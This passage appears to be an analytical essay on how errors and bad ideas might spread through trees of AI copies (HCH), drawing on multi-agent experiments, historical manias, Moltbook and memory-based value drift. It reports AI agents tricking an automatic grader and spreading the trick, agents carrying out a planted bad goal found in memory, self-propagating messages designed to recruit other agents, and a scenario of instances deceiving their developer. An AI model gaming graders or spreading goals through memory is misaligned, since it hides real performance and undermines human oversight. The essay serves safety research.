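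Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Three copies of Mistral-7B, the weakest model, scored 34% on a test of general knowledge when they voted right away and 24% when they talked first. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88% to 84% on school mathematics. The scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a point on every test. All three models are small by current standards, so the larger losses may be a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

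An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models were just being agreeable, so they told the models to maximize their score, with one point for each correct answer. This made no significant difference, and in many cases the agents changed more right answers to wrong ones.

These results suggest that one wrong answer among ten is fairly harmless when all ten helpers had the same question. The danger arises when a parent has the right figure but nearly all the helpers give the same wrong one. This could easily happen among copies, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the tuberculosis example, however, each helper had a different question. Only one said anything about coughs, so the parent has no majority to follow or resist, just one confident answer and perhaps a vague feeling that the number is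 too high. None of the debates covers that situation.

### Agreement without a right answer

Sometimes a group settles on a convention that is neither true nor false. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 identical agents play a game in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, and both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, all 24 agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

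Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference among them. With only Q and M to choose from, new Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preference appeared only after agents had failed to match their partners. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore spread gradually until everyone used it. Testing a single new agent would not have revealed this bias.

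Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. In similar experiments with people, it took about 25% of the group. Among models, it took from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents gave up the weaker letter without any dissenters. A group's resistance to a new idea may therefore depend more on how the idea suits its members than on how many people promote it.

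*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeats the game with twelve models. For the seven where researchers could estimate the size of minority needed, none fell in the human range of 21–25%. Some of the agreement, like the popularity of rivers as a metaphor for time, apparently didn't come from influence at all. Six models agreed as early as the test could detect, and the surviving records for five of them show matches from the first game onward, always on the first name in the list. (Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for each agent.)

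Weak HCH has no equivalent of this game. Sibling copies never interact, each copy has one task, and none earns points for agreeing. Strong HCH comes closer because a copy can talk to the same helper repeatedly. A notebook shared by the whole tree would come closer still.

### Planting a false claim

Planting a false claim makes it easier to tell whether an agent got an error from another agent or made it independently. *From Spark to Fire* introduced a single false claim and tracked which agents adopted it, not counting those that repeated it only to reject it. The paper also estimated the probability that one agent's message would make the next agent adopt the claim, which is close to what uptake means in a tree. This probability was 0.37 when all the agents talked to each other, 0.67 in a star (where everyone talks to one central agent), and 0.92 in a chain. Agents that had adopted the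 claim almost never dropped it, and it eventually reached at least 92% of the agents in each layout.

All of these figures look alarming, because with ten answers per reader, an idea starts to spread once uptake passes 0.1. They overstate the danger for HCH in one respect, since the agents kept reusing each other's text over many rounds, while a parent in weak HCH reads each answer once. They are also weak evidence about persuasion, because the paper's example of a claim is that a project needs a certain version of a software library, and an agent has no particular reason to doubt a colleague about that. The range matters too, because a claim that starts at one leaf and has to get past nine readers would reach the root 47% of the time with an uptake of 0.92, but only about once in 7,700 tries with 0.37.

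A central agent doesn't always spread errors through a team. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports tests on math problems in which researchers made an agent faulty by one of two methods. A star-shaped team's score fell from 36 to 30 or 28, depending on the method. The score of a team in which all the agents talked to each other fell from 28 to 20 or 16, a much larger proportional drop.

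Which agent was faulty also mattered. In a team with a faulty problem-solver, adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14 with either method. Adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 12 with one method and to 2 with the other. Every parent in HCH is the planner for its whole branch, since it writes the questions. A distorted framing near the root could therefore do more damage than a false answer from a leaf, and no one further down would be able to correct it.

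### One route up

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tests teams of agents in several layouts, including a hierarchy. Among tasks that a team had completed without disruption, researchers counted how many it failed when they deliberately disrupted messages between agents. In the worst comparison, hierarchies and chains failed about 97% of these tasks. A flatter layout, with an extra direct branch for the evidence, failed 37–62%. The difference nearly vanished if the fault struck before the evidence had reached the extra branch, so the benefit came from that branch rather than from flatness itself.

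In an HCH tree, each piece of evidence reaches the parent by one route. If a leaf misreports the share of tuberculosis patients who have no cough, the parent can check the figure only by asking again. In strong HCH, the leaf could also send a pointer to the survey behind the figure, which would give the parent a second route to the evidence.

The parent may not know that anything went wrong. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares agents that search the web themselves with agents that delegate the searching to another agent and see only its final answer. When a website refused access, agents working alone answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52–54% for those that delegated. The questions weren't identical, since different pages failed in different runs, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that sees the error message can try another source. A parent who receives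 only a percentage can't tell that the leaf failed to open the survey and relied on memory.

Useful findings can also disappear along the way. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models a tree in which a parent who reads b items keeps each one with probability r(b). The number it passes on is then

ρ(b) = b × r(b).

This is the product of uptake and branching factor from the simple model of spread, but He applies it to true findings. He estimated it from the records of working research agents by checking which search results an agent mentioned in its next message. Agents that had just received ten results mentioned about 3.5 of them.

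If a parent in HCH treated answers the same way, a particular finding from a leaf, such as the discovery that the tuberculosis surveys were fraudulent, would survive nine summaries only about once in 11,500 tries. Yet a product of 3.5 is far above the threshold of 1. A bad idea that one copy in a million comes up with, and that parents mention as readily as anything else, would reach the root of a ten-level tree about 11% of the time. The bad idea has a better chance because about a thousand leaves come up with it, while only one discovers the fraud. The comparison is rough, because mentioning a search result falls far short of believing it.

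By He's formula, each extra layer of summaries loses about 43% of the findings, whatever the shape of the tree. A single reader who sees everything would therefore keep the most information, but a root can't read a billion answers. Depth also has an advantage, according to He's paper. Errors in a temporary agent's working memory disappear when that agent finishes, and the root of a deep tree reads only a few messages, so it has fewer chances to pick up an error. This is a good argument about slips and dead ends, but it doesn't help with memes, because a meme is the kind of error that a temporary agent writes into its summary.

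Errors also enter as questions pass down the tree. He estimated that an agent misunderstands about one in sixteen of the tasks it receives from another agent, though the evidence comes mostly from two systems. If that rate held at every level, about 43% of the leaves in a ten-level tree would have at least one misunderstood question on their path from the root.

The point where branches meet seems to be a general weak spot. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) compares how well information survives in chains, branching trees and layouts where several branches converge on one agent. All four models tested did worst, on average, in the converging layout, though for one it was nearly a tie. An HCH tree branches as questions go down and converges as answers come up.

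### Sometimes later readers clean up

Passing an answer through several models can reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that sound plausible. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of up to three different models and scored each answer for hallucinations on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.42 for the first model to 0.27 for the third. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 79% to 77%, so the later models may have removed some true statements along with the doubtful ones.

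Each model in these chains could see the original question and every earlier answer, which made it easier to notice when something didn't belong. A copy in HCH sees neither the original question nor the earlier answers. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a contrary result for chains. Errors build up steadily from step to step in chains, and grow more slowly in stars and in groups where all the models talk to each other.

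Vaniver's suggestion that each copy pass down the whole history of questions would give copies more context, but more context can also mislead them. Many systems can start a new agent with a complete copy of its parent's conversation. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) found that when the parent had reached a conclusion there and later dropped it, some smaller models acted on the old conclusion, even though the evidence in front of them supported the right answer. They did better when they started without the parent's conversation. A history that contains only questions should be safer than one that includes conclusions, although questions contain assumptions too.

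### The experiment no one seems to have run

These comparisons moderately support using a tree to contain accidental errors. Keeping siblings apart stops them from talking each other out of right answers, and a parent who really checks their work catches some of their mistakes. But the layout also loses true findings and gives each piece of evidence only one route to the top. None of the studies combines several levels, identical copies and a persuasive falsehood, so they don't test the main worry about HCH.

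Experimenters could use the recursive agent systems described at the start. The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* is limited to three levels by default, and sibling agents cannot communicate. A script combines the subagents' results, which are in a fixed format, so an experimenter would have to make the parent agents read prose instead. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains all the instances in a tree together, which might itself change how readily they believe each other.

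An experimenter could take a finished tree, replace one answer with a persuasive falsehood, and rerun only the copies above it. If the false answer is the last one its parent reads, and each new answer is the last one the next copy up reads, nothing else in the tree changes. Even in a ten-level tree, each trial would need only nine new answers. The other 81 answers those nine copies read could stay the same and could come from much smaller trees.

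Varying the depth would help to show why the falsehood spreads. Suppose that parents repeat such falsehoods 20% of the time on average. If each reader is an independent gamble, a falsehood planted d levels below the root gets there with probability

0.2ᵈ,

which is 20% from one level down, 4% from two and 0.8% from three. But perhaps one falsehood in five always works on this model and the rest never do. Then 20% would arrive from any depth. Real results would probably fall somewhere in between, and they would also reflect changes in wording along the way.

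The experiment would need several comparisons. Some trees should get no planted answer, to check whether the copies come up with the idea unprompted. Others should get the same false claim as a bare statement, to separate the effect of the argument from ordinary trust in a helper. A third group should get a claim that is just as surprising but true, such as that the surveys are fraudulent, because a tree that rejects both this and the lament about comfortable officials is ignoring its leaves rather than resisting persuasion. Repeating everything with different models at alternate levels would test how much of the spread comes from the copies being identical.

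It would also be worth asking the root what it is trying to achieve, to catch any change in its values. In some trials, a parent should read the false answer first instead of last. Those trials would need more computation, since the parent's remaining questions might change and their branches would have to run again, but only they could show an idea spreading from one branch to others that never contained it.

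## Observed cases: manias among people and fads among AI agents

An experiment can isolate one cause, but it usually lasts an hour or two and the participants have little to lose. In a real mania, people risk their savings, health or freedom, so history is better evidence of how far a bad idea can go when the stakes are high. It is worse evidence of why this happens, because every mania had several causes and nobody can rerun it. It is also poor evidence of how often bad ideas spread, since historians rarely write about odd beliefs that one person held briefly.

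The way each idea spread from person to person matters for HCH, because a tree of isolated copies has only some of the same channels.

### A dance, a flower and a frightened town

In July 1518, a woman in Strasbourg started dancing in the street and kept going for days. Others joined in, and within about a month there were as many as 400 dancers, if the chronicles are right. The city's leaders at first believed the dancers could recover only by dancing more, so they opened halls and hired musicians, but the outbreak got worse. They then restricted music and dancing and sent the dancers to a shrine of St. Vitus. The historian John Waller, in *A Time to Dance, a Time to Die* (2008), argues that years of hunger and disease had left people so distressed that they fell into a trance. The trance could have taken that form without anyone persuading the dancers of anything new, because people in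 the region already believed that St. Vitus could punish sinners by making them dance.

The Dutch tulip trade of the 1630s is the usual example of a financial mania. The historian Anne Goldgar searched Dutch archives for her book *Tulipmania* (2007) and found that the buyers were a fairly small network of merchants and well-off craftsmen, many of whom knew each other. She found only 37 people who had paid more than 300 guilders (about a skilled craftsman's yearly income) for bulbs, and no bankruptcy that she could blame on tulips. Her findings largely contradict the familiar story, in which people of every class bet all they had on bulbs and the crash of February 1637 ruined the country.

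Prices did rise steeply and collapse, but the legend came largely from pamphlets that mocked the traders. Later authors repeated the pamphlets, and Charles Mackay's popular 1841 book on the madness of crowds brought the story to a much wider public. The trade is therefore a doubtful example of a false idea taking over a population. The legend is a good example, because writers repeated a vivid moral tale for centuries and few of them checked the records. It could spread through text alone, which is also all that copies in HCH can send each other.

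The American day-care panic began in 1983, when a mother told police in Manhattan Beach, California, that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families to ask whether their children had seen or suffered anything similar. Interviewers then spoke to several hundred children, often asking leading questions, and some described secret tunnels and animal sacrifice. The trials ended in 1990 without a conviction. By then prosecutors had brought similar cases across the country, and some defendants spent years in prison before courts overturned the verdicts. The political scientist Ross Cheit has argued that later writers exaggerated the panic in turn, and that some of the famous cases included good evidence of abuse.

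Many of the children gave similar accounts because the same few interviewers had made the same suggestions to each of them. A parent in HCH could easily do this to its helpers. Suppose a parent has read the leaf's page about comfortable officials and asks ten helpers how officials use case counts to avoid dealing with poverty. Each isolated copy will probably supply an example, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

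Some interviewers also believed that abused children usually deny it at first, so they no longer treated a denial as evidence against the accusation. The leaf's argument has the same structure, because if each new estimate of cases only deepens the evasion, no estimate can count against the argument.

### What carried each idea

Researchers have separated some of the causes of the rise of Nazism. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), found that the Nazi Party gained members faster in German towns with more clubs and associations, such as choirs and bowling clubs, which suggests that it recruited through personal contact. Hitler's speeches seem to have mattered less. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert estimated in 2018 that his campaign appearances hardly affected votes, except before the 1932 presidential runoff, when the campaign was unusually short and one-sided. Years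 of schooling apparently had a greater effect. Voigtländer and Voth found in 2015 that Germans who had grown up under the regime were still more antisemitic decades later than those born before or after, especially in places where antisemitism had already been common.

The entries below are rough judgments about the four cases. The last column is about weak HCH, the version without follow-up messages.

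| What carried the idea | Dancing | Tulips | Day-care panic | Nazism | Exists in weak HCH? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status | No | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Hardly |
| Money | No | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat | No |
| Fear | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through text |
| Repeated exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if several answers contain the idea |
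| Argument | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |

Personal contact played a part in all four cases, and weak HCH doesn't have it. This is probably the best historical reason to doubt that HCH would have manias, since few people would have joined the dancers after reading about them in a letter. But weak HCH would still have fear and argument, which did much to spread the day-care panic.

HCH also lacks most of what ended these episodes. Tulip prices collapsed when buyers stopped turning up, juries refused to convict the McMartin defendants, and Nazi Germany lost a war. Believers couldn't prevent these events or explain them away, and without experiments, copies in HCH will rarely encounter anything similar.

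### Why retold ideas end up alike

When Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976, he compared ideas to genes, which last because cells copy them almost perfectly. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people rarely copy ideas. In *Explaining Culture* (1996), he argued that people work out what a speaker probably meant and then produce their own version. If each person changes an idea this much, it should become unrecognizable within a few retellings. It survives only if the changes tend toward versions that people find easy to understand, remember or use, a tendency Sperber called cultural attraction.

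Suppose ten people copy a drawing in turn, each working from the previous person's copy. If the original is a meaningless squiggle, the tenth drawing will look nothing like it. But if the original is a carelessly drawn five-pointed star, the tenth drawing will still be a star, perhaps a neater one, because each person recognizes that it is meant to be a star.

If Sperber is right, a rule against copies quoting each other would do little to stop a bad idea, because the next copy can rebuild it from a hint. Sperber also thought that the direction of attraction depends on people's minds and surroundings, so attraction should be stronger among copies, who all have the same kind of mind.

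Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that AI agents can keep an idea alive by either method. They gave one agent an ideology and a drive to spread it, and let it exchange messages with a second agent. The second agent then lost all memory of the conversation except what it had written to its files, and met a third agent. The chain continued this way for up to ten meetings. In many chains the agents went on recruiting each other while the message changed. A claim about American dominance turned into a technical remark about the agents' dependence on their operating system. A call for AI rights was reduced to its promise to treat the next agent as real. The agents replaced the original idea with something more acceptable to them, much as Sperber would expect.

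Most of the messages that survived intact contained an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word, which is closer to how genes survive. In weak HCH, a human copy with a question to answer has little reason to reproduce a page exactly, but in strong HCH a pointer reproduces the page automatically.

### Are people really so easy to persuade?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who has written with Sperber, thinks stories of manias give a misleading picture of how people form beliefs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argued that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible.

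His main argument is that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, because listeners who kept being harmed by believing what they heard would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust each other, generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans accept far more information from each other than other apes do, and Mercier thinks we can do so safely only because we are good at checking it. He calls this combination "open vigilance". In experiments, people who confidently give the wrong answer to a logic puzzle usually change their minds when they hear a good argument for the right one. By contrast, people with false beliefs about vaccines or elections have generally heard the accurate version and rejected it.

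Mercier also doubts that people fully believe every strange thing they say. Employees who find real evidence that their company is committing crimes tend to keep quiet out of fear, but people who say the CIA organized the September 11 attacks say so loudly and don't seem worried that the CIA will come after them. This is less reassuring about HCH than about ordinary life, where someone can repeat nonsense and still act sensibly. Copies in HCH only write, so an idea that a copy repeats without quite believing it would still reach the copy above.

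The most serious objection is that our vigilance evolved when people mostly heard from others they knew and would meet again, while we hear from strangers, some of whom study how to persuade us. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, compared this to our sense of taste, which guided our ancestors to a healthy diet but misleads us about flavored chips. Mercier agreed there is a mismatch but thought it was modest. He said that even surrounded by cheap food, most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%.

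HCH is very different from the environment people evolved in, where no one received messages from copies of themselves. People usually check what a speaker wants and whether a claim fits what they know, but both checks are weak between copies, who share their aims and memories. Mercier thinks people are most reasonable with friends and colleagues, and sensibly skeptical of claims from sources they can't question. In weak HCH, a reader trusts the writer like a close friend but can't ask follow-up questions.

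In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams raised a different objection to the idea that false beliefs spread like viruses. Einstein's theories of relativity also spread rapidly, he noted, so rapid spread doesn't show that an idea has bypassed anyone's reason. A perfectly rational person can form false beliefs if their sources give them a misleading selection of the evidence. Williams also thinks that people who devote themselves to spreading a group's beliefs do it largely for status and trust within the group. Christian doctrine tells believers to spread the faith, for example, but only a tiny fraction of the world's two billion Christians actively do so.

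If Williams is right about status, HCH has an advantage over people because its copies have no reputation to build. But his point about selective evidence applies to HCH even more than to people. Each copy sees only what the copies below chose to send, so the root could end up with a false belief even if every copy in a branch reasoned well.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a website where AI agents post and comment on each other's posts, opened on January 28, 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. To many observers this looked like a culture machines had created by themselves.

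People turned out to be heavily involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all on one day, and the timing suggests that a single operator ran all four.

To estimate how many agents were acting on their own, Li looked at when they posted. Most of them ran on software that woke them every few hours, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one whose owner kept prompting it should not. For each account, Li calculated

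standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

Li counted 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous because they scored below 0.5. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

The first of these figures is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Over a long record, its score will be

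√(1 − p).

An agent that posts half the time therefore scores about 0.71 and falls in the unclear group, even if no human intervenes. This doesn't explain scores above 1, but an agent with busy and quiet days could reach those without human intervention too.

Li's main check used a security breach that shut the site down for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits the idea that attentive owners were behind them. However, Li describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one place that agents with regular timing are slow to return because they have to wait for their owners, and in another that they return first because they don't need to wait.

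Li also traced six popular themes to the first account to mention each one, and none of the six clearly began with an autonomous agent. This is weak evidence because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts. Only about 15% of all accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. One of the other themes, agents' habit of talking about "my human", came from the site's own instructions.

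People still don't fully control the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write an agent's configuration, but the agent then posts and replies continuously and reacts to what it reads. For HCH, whether the agents passed ideas on to each other matters more than where the ideas came from.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied Moltbook posts up to the middle of March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts for signs of messages designed to spread, such as requests to repost something or save it in memory, and found about 2,000 such posts by some 400 authors. The most prominent campaign asked agents to post on a particular board and to add the same invitation to everything they wrote in future. Some agents complied, but seven accounts with nearly identical schedules wrote most of the posts, and when those seven stopped, so did everyone else.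 The agents who complied had apparently not persuaded their own readers to join.

Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But it had also become popular among people, so some of its spread may have gone through the agents' owners. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that probably no idea had spread from agent to agent. But they searched for explicit requests to pass something on, so they would have missed a framing or a mood that spread without one.

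Studies of the agents' general behavior seem to conflict. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted each community's norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with, and that none gained lasting influence. Both could be true if agents learned what earned upvotes but paid little attention to who said what. HCH has no upvotes, so only the second finding applies to it, and that finding is mildly encouraging.

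In their own experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues got ideas to spread reliably by having a language model improve messages over many generations and keeping the ones that spread best. When an infected agent carried one of the best messages in the file that defined its personality, it passed the message on in about 55% of meetings. At that rate, the number of infected agents would keep growing if each one met two others. The same method failed on an imitation of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message.

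These chains are the closest anyone seems to have come to introducing a persuasive idea among identical copies and tracking it over many levels. Unlike copies in HCH, the agents talked back and forth, often had no other task, and could rewrite their own instructions. Agents with a coding task spread the messages less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. Copies in HCH always have a task, which should protect them in the same way.

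A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves gave agents almost complete immunity. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried more than 150 messages designed to defeat the warning, and none got past the first new agent. This supports the hope that wary copies would resist a bad idea, at least if it openly asks them to pass it on. The warning might stop the leaf's original page, but probably not the milder remark that reaches the third reader.

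### The same spiral in many chats

In 2025, many ChatGPT users came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in their chats. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found that the AI characters in these chats were remarkably alike. They wrote manifestos about consciousness and recursion and were almost religiously devoted to spirals. Many also got their users to post "seeds", prompts designed to bring out a similar character in someone else's chat.

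The timing suggests that most of the characters had a common cause, although the seeds look like contagion, and about half of the few that Lopez tried on a newer model worked. Almost nothing like the characters appeared before January 2025. The number of cases jumped around the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most of them, and fell in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew it. Some users had thought their insights were theirs alone and were upset to find that strangers had published the same ones, which makes sense if one model was giving everyone the same ideas. Lopez also suspected that the blissful conversations between instances of Claude were the same phenomenon.

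Papadopoulos and colleagues found further evidence for a common cause. Their most successful messages were full of talk about consciousness, resonance and networks of nodes, whatever ideology the messages promoted. When the researchers asked a model to write messages from scratch, most of these themes appeared about as often as in messages that had survived many rounds of selection. Models seem to associate the themes with spreading ideas before any spreading happens. The themes probably also help messages spread somewhat, since messages without them usually spread less well.

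No one knows how common the spiral characters were, because Lopez searched by hand for a pattern instead of sampling chats at random. But like the rivers in models' answers about time, the case shows that similar ideas can appear in many separate conversations with little contact between them.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that Lopez had written a lot about the texts and little about why people shared them. The commenter argued that users who believed a conscious being needed their help would naturally post its messages, and that comparing these users to a parasite's hosts explained nothing. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the AI had also given users an inflated sense of their importance. Both explanations would apply to a conscientious copy who believes that the root urgently needs to hear something.

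*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, argues that a pattern of text is spreading and that the character is only a symptom of it. On this view, a character can be completely sincere while the text it produces persists because of its effect on readers. The follow-up also predicts that if the patterns are really evolving, they should split into distinct varieties by late 2026, each suited to a different way of spreading. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still described the spiral as the central image in these communities, but it relied on Lopez's post for that description, so the prediction remains untested.

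A false claim can also reach many chats at once from a single source. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* mentions an eye disease that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Language models later presented it to users as real. Copies in HCH would have a similar problem with any false claim that the person had read and believed before being copied.

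### Values that spread through memory

Many AI agents can now save notes that later instances read. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, May 2025) describes how bad values might spread this way. For example, an AI might occasionally dislike how its developer treats AI systems. Usually this would have no effect, but once in a while an instance would leave a note urging future instances to care about the problem. Some of those instances would agree and write stronger notes. Eventually most instances would share a goal that almost none had at the start, and they might be willing to deceive the developer to achieve it.

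Mallen argues that values concerned with long-term influence have a built-in advantage, because an instance that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Tests before release could easily miss these values, because they would be rare then and would become common only after a long series of notes. Possible remedies include keeping several separate memories, erasing them periodically, and using instances without memory as monitors.

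One reply to *The case for countermeasures* is that training puts more pressure on an AI's values than a collection of notes does, and that the pressure from notes is likely more benign. So if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, notes probably won't either. The reply includes the caveat that this is less convincing if the developer worked hard to prevent such values during training and did nothing about them afterward.

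In 2025, Mallen knew of no clear example. Several partial ones have appeared since:

- Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points to the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The habit spread through public posts on the internet, so this is an example of a trait spreading after release but not of spread through an AI's private memory.
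- According to Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, agents in separate test runs at OpenAI left each other notes in July 2026, and later agents built on them. In experiments of their own, Das and colleagues deliberately gave an agent a bad goal, which a later, normal agent read in its memory and carried out in 58% of runs.
- Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. After nearly an hour they had solved 37. One agent then discovered how to trick the automatic grader, and the trick spread through the agents' shared library of knowledge. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34.

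The DeepMind case is the clearest, because nobody planted the trick and some agents were reluctant to use it at first. Willingness to use the trick spread among the agents, which is closer to a change in values than to the spread of a false belief. But the trick worked, so agents had an obvious reason to adopt it, and DeepMind's researchers said that competition between agents added to the pressure. Copies in weak HCH have no shared library and nothing to compete for. None of the three cases shows what Mallen described, a long-term goal that arises by itself and then spreads through memory.

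Ideas could spread this way between runs of weak HCH through the memory of the person being copied, even though each copy starts fresh and leaves behind only an answer. If someone runs HCH every week and is slightly changed by reading each answer before being copied again, an idea that persuaded the root in one run would be in the mind of every copy in the next, including the leaves. Making every copy from the same original snapshot would prevent this, but the copies would never learn from earlier runs.
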